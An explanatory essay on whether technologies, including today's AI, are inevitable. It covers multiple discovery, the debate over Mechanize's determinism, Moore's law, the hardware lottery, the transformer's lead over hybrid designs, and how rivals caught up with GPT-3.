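The Poisson curve itself is now in doubt. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for breakthroughs that had replaced the same earlier work. They used a measure called the disruption index:

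D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

N_i counts later papers that cite the new paper but not its references, N_j counts those that cite both, and N_k counts those that cite only the references. A high D suggests that researchers have stopped using the older work. Li and colleagues took 12,564 heavily cited papers with a D above 0.2 and grouped those that had displaced the same most-cited reference. The number of papers per group had a long tail, with more large groups than a Poisson distribution would give. They found the same pattern in Merton's 264 historical cases, Simonton's 1,434 and 880 from a database of protein structures.

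A long tail suggests that some problems attract crowds while most attract few people. Suppose a tenth of possible discoveries have 5.5 finders on average and the rest have 0.5, which keeps the overall average at 1. Multiples would be 39% of the discoveries made, almost the same as before, but 55% of possible discoveries would go unmade instead of 37%. People would miss only 0.4% of the popular ones and 61% of the neglected ones. Convergence is therefore much easier to believe for a problem that thousands of people are working on, as in AI today, than for the ideas they ignore.

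Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, and that funding and collaboration affect how and when they happen. Their data can't establish inevitability, because a database of published papers doesn't include discoveries that could have been made but weren't. The index can also miss simultaneous discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) points out that when one of two matching papers cites the other, the index wrongly treats later papers that cite both as building on older work.

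### When two inventions are the same

Any count of multiples depends on how researchers decide which discoveries match. Li and colleagues treat two papers as equivalent if they build on the same idea to address similar problems. One of their examples is the double helix of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick proposed in 1953, the year Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling also published on its structure. But Watson and Crick had seen X-ray results from Franklin's laboratory, so the two pairs did not work independently. Their other example is better because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately showed that no mechanical procedure can settle every mathematical question, Church with a notation for functions and Turing with an imaginary machine.

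Energy conservation is a standard example of multiple discovery. Thomas Kuhn thought the people who share the credit had found different parts of what later became one theory, and *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) repeats his judgement that this was not really a simultaneous discovery.

Kelly separates the concept of an invention from its details. Historians have listed 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, and their bulbs differed in the shape of the filament, the wire and the base. On this view, the electric bulb was inevitable, but Edison's version of it was not. The inventor Danny Hillis told Kelly that tens of thousands of people may think of a possibility, but fewer than one in ten of them imagine how to do it, and each further stage towards a working device cuts the number about tenfold again. Usually only one person gets the invention widely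 adopted. Whether several people count as having independently made the same invention therefore depends partly on which stage is counted.

This distinction is reasonable, but it is easy to find convergence when inventions are described so broadly, and people often care about the details. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States separately derived the four-factor formula, which engineers use to work out whether a nuclear chain reaction can sustain itself. Their formulas were essentially the same, but only two teams used them in their experiments. Two physicists at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris invented a transistor about two months after Bell Labs did. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an earlier version of Kelly's chapter, adds that Westinghouse saw no market for transistors in France and closed the laboratory, while American companies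 invested heavily in semiconductors.

Simultaneous inventors usually share most of their history. Darwin and Wallace had both read Thomas Malthus on population, and the wartime physicists all knew about nuclear fission, whose discovery was published before secrecy began. With a different common background, all of the rivals might have pursued something else. Simultaneous inventions are therefore good evidence about what would happen if one inventor disappeared, but weak evidence about what would happen if history ran again from a much earlier date.

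Without one particular person, a discovery can come years later. Walter Isaacson, Albert Einstein's biographer, thought that someone else would have found special relativity, but not for at least ten years.

### The case that AI's future is already written

Three founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, apply this reasoning to AI in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever people now choose. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't keep it from the valley floor. Kelly claimed less, since he left the form of each invention open.

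Barnett and colleagues argue that technologies depend on earlier ones, forming a tree that nobody designed. For example, people could not make a telescope until they could grind lenses. The argument also draws on simultaneous discoveries. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines a month apart in 1937. Barnett and colleagues infer from such cases that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist. Their recent example is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. Judging by the revenue of the chip company Nvidia, enough compute (the calculation used to train or run a model) for a system like GPT-4 existed only from about 2020.

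Barnett and colleagues argue that societies can restrict a technology with good substitutes, such as nuclear power, but not one that offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. They put full automation in the second group. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, whereas a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. In their view, companies and countries that rely on human workers would fall behind, so machines that replace people will supplant tools that merely assist them. They also think this would be good, because it could bring material abundance and medical cures.

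Some inventions cannot come before others, but that doesn't determine which one comes next. One attempt to map these dependencies, a technology tree described by its maker in the magazine Asterisk, has over 1,550 technologies and more than 1,700 links between them. Some of the technologies came long after their prerequisites. People had water clocks at least 3,500 years ago and blown glass about 2,000 years ago, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after the first mechanical clocks in Europe. The tree's maker does not think anyone can use it to predict the next big technology.

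The GPT-4 example is suggestive, but much weaker than it looks. A lag of two years shows that at least one company was ready to use the compute once it existed. To judge whether GPT-4 depended on that company, we would need to know how long the next developer would have taken without its example. The lag also depends on the starting point. Barnett and colleagues count from compute, which in hindsight was the last prerequisite to arrive and so gives the shortest lag. If they had counted from 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind GPT-4, the lag would have been five years. The compute itself also came from people's choices, since companies built and bought the chips partly because earlier AI research had gone well.

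The last step is a serious argument about cost. If machines could do every job as well as people and more cheaply, competition would strongly favour them. But this doesn't show when such machines might arrive, or that they must resemble the ones companies are building now.

The essay omits Merton's second condition, that enough people pay attention. This is the condition that people can most easily change. Attention may not be scarce in AI at present, but funding and fashion helped draw it there.

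### What isolated civilisations show

Societies that developed without contact are a better test because they did not share a recent history. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Aztec and Spanish societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list what both had by then, including irrigated agriculture, street grids, the concept of zero, currency, monumental stone buildings, tax officials and standing armies.

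Kelly tried to measure this kind of convergence. He took 53 prehistoric innovations that the archaeologist John Troeng believed had arisen independently in Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia with Australia, and compared the order in which they appeared in each region. The three sequences had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. When he added the Americas, where 22 of the innovations also arose, the figure was 0.85.

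These numbers support a common broad sequence from simple tools to complex ones, but not a fixed order of individual inventions. Troeng's list leaves out anything that only one region invented, so it can't show how much the regions differed. Some inventions also had to come before others, since nobody can weave textiles without thread. And even rough agreement produces a high correlation. If two regions made the same inventions in each of four successive ages, with equal numbers in each age but a random order within it, the usual rank correlation between them would still be about 0.94.

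Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, replied to Mechanize in *Technocalvinism* with examples of societies that developed differently. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya built raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but had no carts. A common explanation is that Mesoamerica had no suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry packs, not to pull carts. He also points out that many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas never formed states. He also cites techniques that people lost. Greeks built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

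Barnett and colleagues have some good answers. They claim only rough similarity and allow for local circumstances, such as having no ox to pull a cart, which makes the cart less useful. Printing and digital storage have also made techniques much harder to lose. A weaker answer is that wheels, states and durable concrete are now nearly everywhere. Mexico got carts from the Spanish, and as Drago says, the spread of an invention is different from its independent invention, and only independent invention is evidence of convergence.

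The wheeled toys also show that an invention can be "inevitable" in two senses. On his blog, The Technium, Kelly distinguishes inventions that someone makes at least once from those that people widely adopt. He considers the first kind of inevitability trivial, because sooner or later some tinkerer will build almost anything that can be built. The Aztec wheel was inevitable at most in this first sense. A claim that machines will take over nearly all work is about adoption, and the number of people who invent something is poor evidence that it will be widely adopted.

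Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, warns against choosing which societies count as evidence by their results. If we define a civilisation as a society with writing, cities and stone monuments, then all civilisations will have converged on those things. Maas also argues in *No True Scotland* that the surviving record is biased. In the second century, the Kushan people built wooden towers 400 to 700 feet tall in what is now Peshawar. Lightning eventually burned them down, and very little remains. Stone lasts longer than wood, so archaeologists may see more similarity between past societies than there was.

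Maas accepts that recent societies may teach us more about our own future. He quotes the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who thought that technical change followed a clearer path under capitalism than in ancient China or Rome, because economic pressures guided it. This is probably the best reply a determinist can make to the old cases. But nobody can check whether a separate industrial civilisation would have followed the same path, because the modern world is so closely connected that it has only one history.

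### Could the claim turn out to be false?

Drago's most important objection is that nothing could count against the Mechanize view. If a society abandons a technology, a defender of the view can say that the technology never offered a decisive advantage. If a technology appears a thousand years late, the defender can say that it still appeared in the end. The defender is then inferring each technology's importance from what happened to it.

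The charge that the claim can't be refuted is fair to the broad version, that the same technologies come in the same order. It is less fair to the narrower version, which covers only technologies that bring a quick, overwhelming advantage and have no good substitute. People could refute that version by keeping such a technology out of use for a long time, as long as someone had judged its advantages beforehand. Barnett and colleagues consider human cloning as an apparent counterexample, and answer that its benefits would take many decades to appear and that it became feasible only a generation ago. Their answer at least shows what kind of case would trouble them. But they don't say how long a technology would have to go unused to refute the claim, and the narrower version doesn't support the statement that humanity will develop everything in roughly the same way.

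Other critics argue that history is too sensitive to small events for the same inventions to come whoever made them. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm, and may have prevented a nuclear war. His case shows that one person can greatly affect whether a civilisation survives, but not that survivors in different histories would invent different things, since many small disturbances can shift the dates of inventions without changing what people eventually invent.

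### Who gains from calling it inevitable

The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago considers this the essay's purpose, because capable AI researchers are scarce and people are more willing to work on something troubling if they believe it will happen anyway. He calls this attitude "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved, and says it excuses people from responsibility for what they build.

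Mechanize's commercial interest is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but not to think it wrong. Hall and Héroult's discovery of the same process is evidence that doesn't depend on what Mechanize sells. Drago has a company too, and he wants talented people to build AI that assists workers. He also says that people who believed an outcome was inevitable would have no need to work for it. This doesn't follow, because someone may expect an outcome in any case and still want it sooner.

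If getting automation sooner matters enough to found a company over, then people are responsible for when it arrives. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a writer who accepts a good deal of technological determinism, makes this point with the essay's own image. Water runs downhill, but some of it stays in lakes and glaciers for a very long time. India, Canada and Australia would all have left British rule eventually, but partition displaced millions of Indians, while Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully. Someone who speeds up automation leaves society less time to prepare, and is responsible for that even if automation was inevitable.

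This dispute is older than modern AI. The MIT Technology Review column *Prophets of Inevitability* complained that people who announce a future driven by technology are in effect advising everyone else to give up their part in choosing it. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that forecasts of an unavoidable transformation rest more on beliefs about history than on technical knowledge. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a law of accelerating progress from coal output, and he later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Sceptics have also misjudged curves. In 2005 one of them, Theodore Modis, expected internet use to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has passed 90%.

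Fisher and Severini add that the belief can be partly self-fulfilling. A company that expects its rivals to build a transformative technology has a reason to build it first, and its rivals can reason the same way. The race that follows seems to confirm the belief, even though the belief helped cause it.

### A position between the two

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, the economist Matt Clancy asks whether people would invent the wheel, the steam engine and the computer again if history were rerun from shortly after our species evolved. Clancy concludes that path dependence is probably quite strong but has limits. People can greatly affect the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but the major paradigms will tend to appear eventually in one form or another.

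The case for strong path dependence starts from the number of possible inventions. New technologies often combine old ones, and the 1,550 entries in the historical tree alone would give about 1.2 million pairs and more than 600 million groups of three. People have tried few of these combinations, and not very systematically. Of the ideas they do try, fewer get an early lead, often by accident, and increasing returns then protect that lead.

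On the other side, Clancy suggests that most combinations may be useless, so different societies would choose from the same small set. Inventors can discover the same regularities in nature by many routes. Unlike biological evolution, they can also look ahead and reject many bad options without building them.

Clancy suspects this conclusion is right but has not shown it. Still, it fits the evidence better than either extreme. Multiples show that inventors are often replaceable, and the chance model suggests that replacements may take years or decades to appear. Isolated societies separately developed farming, metalwork and writing, but they differed greatly in what they built and used.

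Clancy's view is hard to apply to AI because it is unclear what counts as a major paradigm. If the paradigm is machines that can do intellectual work, the view implies that they would probably have been invented in most histories that reached electronic computing. But the paradigm could also be very large neural networks that learn from human writing and run on graphics chips. These might be the only practical route to such machines, or they might be a detail that could have been different.

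## What has held AI on its present course?

The graphics chips that run today's neural networks belong to a trajectory that people have deliberately kept going for sixty years. In 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip company Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year, and he predicted that it would reach 65,000 within ten years. In 1975 he slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years, and chipmakers kept close to this pace for decades, mainly by making transistors smaller.

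Physics limits how small a transistor can be but doesn't determine when chipmakers will reach that limit. The industry had to agree on a timetable because different suppliers make the new optics, chemicals, measuring instruments and design software that each generation of chips needs. A supplier that is ready three years early has no customers, and one that is three years late delays everyone else. From the early 1990s the American chipmakers' trade body organised roadmaps, and an international version followed at the end of the decade. Engineers from rival companies wrote down the dimensions they expected up to fifteen years ahead and marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. Companies then tried to beat the schedule, and in the late 1990s new generations came about every two years instead of the three the roadmap had assumed.

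In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that Moore's law is a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chipmakers expect density to double by a certain date, assume that their competitors will manage it, and invest enough to keep up. Approaches that nobody expects to improve get little money and fall behind, which then seems to confirm that they were unpromising. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This supports MacKenzie's argument, because a trend that needs so much extra effort would not have continued by itself.

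Shared expectations can explain why an industry pushes one approach as far as it will go, but they can't explain how far that is. Chip designers expected processors to keep running faster, and Intel planned for speeds of about 10 gigahertz. But shrinking the transistors no longer cut their power use in proportion, the chips ran too hot, and in 2004 Intel cancelled its next fast design. Designers began putting several processors on each chip instead, which helps only if a program can split its work into parts that run at the same time.

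### A new paradigm or a stage of the last one?

Whether AI continues the trajectory of computing or starts a new one depends partly on how broadly one defines a paradigm. The economist Carlota Perez studies techno-economic paradigms, which are clusters of related technologies together with the institutions and habits that societies build around them. She counts five since the Industrial Revolution and dates the latest, information technology, from Intel's first microprocessor in 1971. She places AI within this paradigm, as a powerful later development that relies on the same chips, software and networks. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) likewise treats AI as the fourth phase of digitalization. Earlier phases made it cheaper to store information, run processes and coordinate businesses, and AI makes it cheaper to produce software.

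In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generating a New Paradigm?*, Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues (2024) accept that AI grew out of information technology and use patent records to examine whether it has begun to form a new paradigm. Their data cover about 100,000 inventions and 23,915 companies, universities and other applicants that sought at least one AI patent between 2000 and 2016. They reasoned that a new paradigm would spread beyond its original industry, bring in young firms that disrupt the established leaders, and lead to further inventions.

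| Measure | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI patents from core information-technology industries | About 50% | About 35% |
| Share from service industries outside that core | About 12% | 36% |
| Share from the year's 50 most active applicants | About 50% | Below 30% |
| Share of the year's applicants who were new to AI | Just above 55% (2006) | Almost 70% |
| Average age of applicants at their first AI patent | 19 years (2006) | 12 years |

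The leaders also changed more from year to year. By 2016, an applicant's rank in AI patents one year barely predicted its rank the next, while the same applicants' ranks in other patents stayed very stable.

The top 50 applicants' share of AI patents fell partly because the number of applicants with an AI patent grew, from 804 in 2000 to 5,531 in 2016. The top 50 therefore went from 6% of applicants to less than 1%. Their advantage over the average applicant still grew. On these figures, the average top-50 applicant had about eight times as many AI patents as the average applicant in 2000, and around thirty times as many in 2016.

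The evidence that AI leads to other inventions is also uncertain. In the three years after their first AI patent, applicants applied for 79% more patents in other fields than in the three years before, while non-AI patenting across the whole sample grew by only about 6%. But organisations may move into AI when they are expanding their research anyway, and Damioli and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proper comparison group. Their sample has too few American applicants, and it ends the year before researchers at Google introduced the transformer.

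Perez could accept every trend in the table, since computers also spread from the companies that made them to the rest of the economy. The patents are good evidence that AI was spreading and attracting newcomers, but they can't show whether it was becoming something other than information technology. Under Dosi's definition, which is narrower and easier to apply, a new paradigm changes how engineers solve problems and what they count as progress. AI has clearly been through one such change.

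### Rules, networks and video games

Two traditions have competed since the 1950s. Researchers in the symbolic tradition wrote down knowledge as symbols and logical rules, and in the 1980s they built expert systems, programs that contained specialists' rules of thumb. They made progress by capturing more knowledge and reasoning with it correctly. Researchers in the neural tradition connected many simple units and used a program to adjust the strength of the connections based on examples. They measured progress by how few errors the network made on examples not used in training.

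The neural tradition spent decades in the minority. The earliest networks had a single layer of adjustable connections, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that they couldn't compute certain quantities unless their units were connected to every input. Networks with several layers could do more, but researchers thought training them would take far too much computation. Two methods of training them appeared in the 1980s. One, for a design called the Boltzmann machine, adjusts each connection using only information from nearby units, as the brain seems to do. The other, backpropagation, works backwards from the final error through the whole network. Fishman and Hancox-Li recount in *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) that researchers chose backpropagation because it was much more efficient, although it resembles the brain less.

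The computers of the time were still too slow to show what the method could do. The solution was the graphics chip, which companies developed for video games rather than AI. Drawing a scene in a game requires much the same arithmetic for millions of points, and a computer can work on many of them at once, so these chips have a large number of simple processors working side by side. Training a neural network mostly consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, which can be divided up in the same way. Symbolic programs gained much less because they often follow branching chains of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before.

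In 2007 the chip company Nvidia released software that let programmers use its graphics chips for other calculations. Five years later Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained an image-recognition network, AlexNet, on two gaming cards in about six days. It won a major competition with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) describes how success then attracted investment, which paid for more data and computing infrastructure and further strengthened neural networks' position. These are the increasing returns of Arthur's model, but neural networks got their early lead from the demand for gaming chips.

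### The hardware lottery and the bitter lesson

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, named this kind of luck in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades before they won it. Hooker's more recent example is the capsule network, which Hinton and colleagues designed to recognise objects from different angles. It needs operations that existing chips and software handle badly. She feared that more specialised chips would make it even more expensive to pursue unusual ideas.

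Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, had drawn a very different lesson from much the same history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built human knowledge into their programs and did well for a time, but others then overtook them with more general methods that used more compute. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion in 1997 largely by searching an enormous number of positions. Sutton thought that search and learning would keep outperforming built-in human knowledge, because both improve with more compute and compute keeps getting cheaper.

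The two essays are more compatible than they look, because Sutton compared broad classes of method, whereas Hooker mostly argues about which method within a class succeeds. Cheaper compute helps only the methods that can use it, and that depends on how the chips work. If chips improve mainly by doing more things at once, a method that has to take one step at a time will gain little. Sutton gives good reasons to expect that learning would have replaced hand-written rules in most possible histories with cheap computing, but much weaker reasons to expect the particular networks that people use now.

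The transformer is a useful test case. Before it, most language programs used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. The transformer uses a mechanism called attention, which calculates how relevant each earlier word is to the current one. In training, it can process every position in a text at once, while a traditional recurrent network must process them in order. This makes the transformer much better suited to graphics chips, which might be the whole reason it replaced recurrent networks.

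Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, provide evidence that the transformer's advantage isn't only its speed on parallel chips. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the standard kind of recurrent network, with up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and compared how many calculations each design needed to predict text equally accurately. This measure leaves out differences in speed. The transformer still needed about 8 times fewer calculations to reach an easy accuracy target and 29 times fewer to reach a harder one.

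Its advantage grows because the two designs improve with compute at different rates. Suppose that with compute C, an LSTM's error above the lowest possible level is aC^(−α), and a transformer's is bC^(−β), where β is larger than α. Let f be the factor by which the transformer saves compute. It matches the LSTM when

b(C/f)^(−β) = aC^(−α)

which gives

f = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If α were four-fifths of β, f would grow as C^0.2, so a thousand times more compute would make the transformer's advantage about four times as large.

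Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to the compute typical of notable models in 2023 and estimated that better methods had cut the compute needed by a factor of 3,360 since the LSTM. Moving to the early transformer accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and the amount of training text for another 3.7, and all the other changes they covered for only 2.6. Because the factors multiply, it is fair to compare them by their logarithms. By that measure, the transformer accounts for 72% of the progress and the rebalancing for 16%.

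These estimates extrapolate far beyond the models trained for the study. They also stop at 2023, leaving out most of the recent work on models that reason at length before answering. But the two big changes still account for most of the gain even if the difference between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller than measured.

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published formulas for how a model improves with size, data and compute, which gave AI companies something like the chipmakers' roadmap. The formulas overestimated how large a model should be for a given amount of text, and a team at DeepMind corrected them in 2022 after testing at larger scale. It isn't clear how many developers had followed the original formulas. Any that did based their spending on the same mistaken forecast for about two years.

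A steady curve of progress may also come from very few changes. Measured against LSTMs, a series of increasingly large transformers of one recent type becomes about 63% more efficient each year. Measured against ordinary transformers, the same series doesn't improve after the first step, because only the compute budgets are growing. As with Moore's law, the trend would then last only while people keep paying for it, and anything that limited compute, such as an energy shortage or controls on chip exports, would slow this kind of progress too.

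### Has research narrowed?

Unequal research effort weakens the comparison with LSTMs, and more careful measurement can't correct for it. Researchers spent years learning how to train large transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on how to do the same for LSTMs, so they could not rule out that better settings would close some of the gap. As with the steam car, an alternative may look poor partly because few people have worked on it.

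Fishman and Hancox-Li raised this problem in 2022, when transformers already led the rankings in language, image recognition and speech. They describe two waves in which machine learning became more uniform. Around 2015, deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) displaced other methods. Later, the transformer began to replace other kinds of neural network. They suggest that transformers may have overtaken convolutional networks, the older design for images, partly because of path dependence.

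Later experiments on images support them. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), Zhuang Liu and colleagues updated a convolutional network with training methods and design details from transformers, and it performed as well as the transformers of the time. At least some of the transformers' lead over convolutional networks had come from how people trained the networks, not from the transformer's central idea.

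Benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare models, can also help keep AI on its present course. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue in *Making Intelligence* that benchmarks can form a feedback loop with particular types of model. Researchers choose tasks that existing models can attempt, then improve those models to score better on the tasks. An approach with different strengths would have trouble showing them on these benchmarks.

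Klinger and colleagues tried to measure whether such pressures had reduced variety. They took AI papers from 1.84 million articles on the preprint site arXiv, ending in August 2020, and used a program to sort their vocabulary into topics. One of their three kinds of measure, the Rao–Stirling index, combines how evenly papers are spread over topics with how different the topics are:

D = Σ d_ij · p_i · p_j

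Here p_i and p_j are the shares of two different topics, d_ij is the distance between them, and the sum covers every ordered pair. For two topics with equal shares and a distance of 1, D is 0.5. If one topic's share grows to 90%, D falls to 0.18.

On this index and on a simpler measure of balance, the variety of AI research rose strongly after 2012 but stopped rising in 2017. It did not clearly fall, but it stagnated even though the number of papers was growing very quickly. The third measure, which ignores how many papers each topic has, levelled off earlier.

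In random samples of 1,000 papers, those involving companies were less varied on every measure. The difference is less certain when Klinger and colleagues compare 188 organisations and allow for how much each published, with only five of eighteen calculations showing companies to be clearly less varied than other organisations. MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were among the narrowest organisations, as were Google and Microsoft, though with wide margins of error. Large and prestigious universities may therefore be narrowing the field along with companies.

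Two studies from 2026 find a stronger trend in computer science as a whole. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 7.2 million papers and measured how unequally the main keywords share attention, on a scale where 0 means perfectly equal. The figure stayed near 0.26 from 1990 until 2017, then rose to 0.33 within eight years. AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40% to over 55%. When researchers changed subfield, 54% of the moves were into AI. If as many researchers had left AI as joined it, this figure couldn't have exceeded 50%, so AI was gaining people, though less dramatically than 54% might suggest.

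*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the full text of pairs of papers from 2015 to 2025. Computer-science papers became more alike at an almost steady rate, slightly more slowly after 2021, while the similarity of mathematics and physics papers hardly changed. The paper attributes the convergence in computer science to researchers concentrating on deep learning and generative AI. This convergence began before ChatGPT and even before the transformer, so the sharp break in 2017 that Lu and colleagues found may depend on their measure.

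Neither study shows that the methods within AI have become less varied. When a database specialist starts working on AI, computer science becomes more uniform, but the specialist may bring a new idea into AI. Lu and colleagues argue, however, that each breakthrough uses up the variety that the next one must come from. They counted nouns in abstracts as ideas and found that the number in use grew and then fell back after AlexNet, and did so more steeply after the transformer. A noun is a crude substitute for an idea, and they accept that the years since 2022 are too few for a firm conclusion. Their worry is still reasonable, because neural networks survived for decades as a minority interest.

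Closer counts of AI methods show that one design can replace another very quickly. *Citations Are Late* (2026) reports that the share of language-processing papers using recurrent networks fell from 43% in 2016 to 7% in 2022, while the share using transformers rose from zero to 47%. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that scientists in other fields who use machine learning relied heavily on convolutional networks between 2015 and 2021 but have used them less since. *Paper Espresso* (2026) describes a similar move in image generation from an older convolutional design to transformers.

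Recurrent and convolutional networks both looked established, but neither kept its position. If the transformer is locked in, it must have some protection that they lacked. With each change, though, researchers replaced only the arrangement of the network and kept the graphics chips, backpropagation, the software and the large collections of data. They have had little reason to abandon neural networks altogether, and doing so would be much harder.

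### What leaving the transformer would cost

The transformer needs much more computation as texts get longer, which gives people a reason to look for alternatives. Attention compares each word with all the earlier ones, so a text of 1,000 words needs about half a million comparisons and a text of 10,000 words needs about 50 million. A recurrent network updates a summary of fixed size once for each word, so ten times as much text takes only ten times as much work. But the summary can lose details, whereas attention can go back to the exact word.

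Linear attention is a family of designs that needs less computation than standard attention. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) explains that its attention can be too spread out for tasks that depend on finding a precise word, such as completing computer code, and that this has limited its use in commercial systems. Newer versions have more selective control over what information they keep, and have done well in large language models.

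The most successful challengers are hybrids, which use mostly recurrent layers but keep some attention for exact recall. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI built one with 7 billion parameters, more than 200 times the size of the largest model in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. They replaced most of the attention layers in their transformer, Olmo 3, with a recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that the hybrid did better on standard evaluations and made significantly better use of additional compute. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) notes that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next also combines Gated DeltaNet with attention, so at least one large company has taken the idea beyond academic research.

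These results are hard to reconcile with a strong lock-in to the pure transformer. They don't show that hybrids would be better at the scale of the most capable models, and *Olmo Hybrid* says there is no consensus on whether the likely benefits justify the risk and effort of scaling up new designs. A company that trains a very large hybrid bears the cost if it fails, while competitors can copy it if it works. Small trials offer limited reassurance because, as the LSTM comparison showed, an advantage can depend heavily on scale. A design that does slightly worse in a cheap experiment might do better in an expensive one, but few people would pay for the larger test.

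Switching is getting cheaper in one respect. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites several methods for turning a trained transformer into a hybrid, so a developer need not throw away the original investment. QWERTY typists lacked this advantage because they could not transfer their skill to another keyboard.

The return of recurrence also fits Hooker's argument. Older recurrent networks wasted the power of graphics chips because they had to work through a text in order. Gated DeltaNet rearranges the calculation so that much of its training runs in parallel. Adapting recurrence to existing chips brought it back into use without the need for chips made for it.

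How easily the next design can succeed will therefore depend partly on how specialised chips become. Google's AI chips, in use since 2015, are built mainly to multiply large tables of numbers, an operation nearly every current neural network needs. Such chips make it harder to abandon neural networks, but not especially hard to switch from one kind of network to another. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced a chip that would run only transformers. A company that filled its data centres with chips like that would save money while it used transformers, but would have to replace its hardware to adopt even a hybrid.

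Some alternatives don't suit today's machines. In a spiking network, a unit responds only when its inputs change, as a biological neuron does, which uses much less energy. Fishman and Hancox-Li note that researchers have proposed such networks since the 1990s but they never became popular, largely because standard hardware runs them poorly. Someone would have to pay for new chips, new software and years of tuning before knowing how well they could work.

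## Why do AI capabilities spread once one developer has them?

The chips, software and published methods that hold AI on its present course also make it hard for a developer to keep a new capability to itself. Rivals usually have most of what they need to build something similar, and how soon they do so depends on what they know and can afford. Everyone else can obtain such a model only if someone publishes one or fails to guard it. The spread of a capability from its first developer to many others is called proliferation, whether they build their own version or obtain an existing model.

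### How rivals caught up with GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters. The company soon let customers use the model over the internet but kept the parameters, or weights, private. Several other companies already had the transformer design, enough text and enough chips, but they had lacked good evidence that a model more than a hundred times larger than OpenAI's previous one would be worth the money. The paper provided that evidence, along with the model's size and details of its training, so copying GPT-3 was much less risky than building it had been.

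DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model larger than GPT-3, by the end of 2020 but didn't announce it for another year. In May 2022 Meta offered researchers a model the same size as GPT-3 and published the log its engineers had kept of crashes and restarts during training. More often, this kind of know-how spreads when people change jobs. Several researchers who worked on GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. All eight researchers who introduced the transformer have left Google at some point, most of them to start companies.

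Training also became cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing. Two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people don't have to pay to train their own model and need only enough hardware to run the published one. Weights are a file that can be copied, whereas a state that wants nuclear weapons needs scarce material however well it knows the physics. When Meta offered its Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, someone posted the weights online within about a week.

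As with GPT-4, the rivals' success doesn't show when they would have built such a model without OpenAI's example.

### What a fixed capability costs later

If the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C₀ / r^t

where C₀ is the original cost. For a training run that first costs $100 million, threefold and sixfold yearly falls give very different results.

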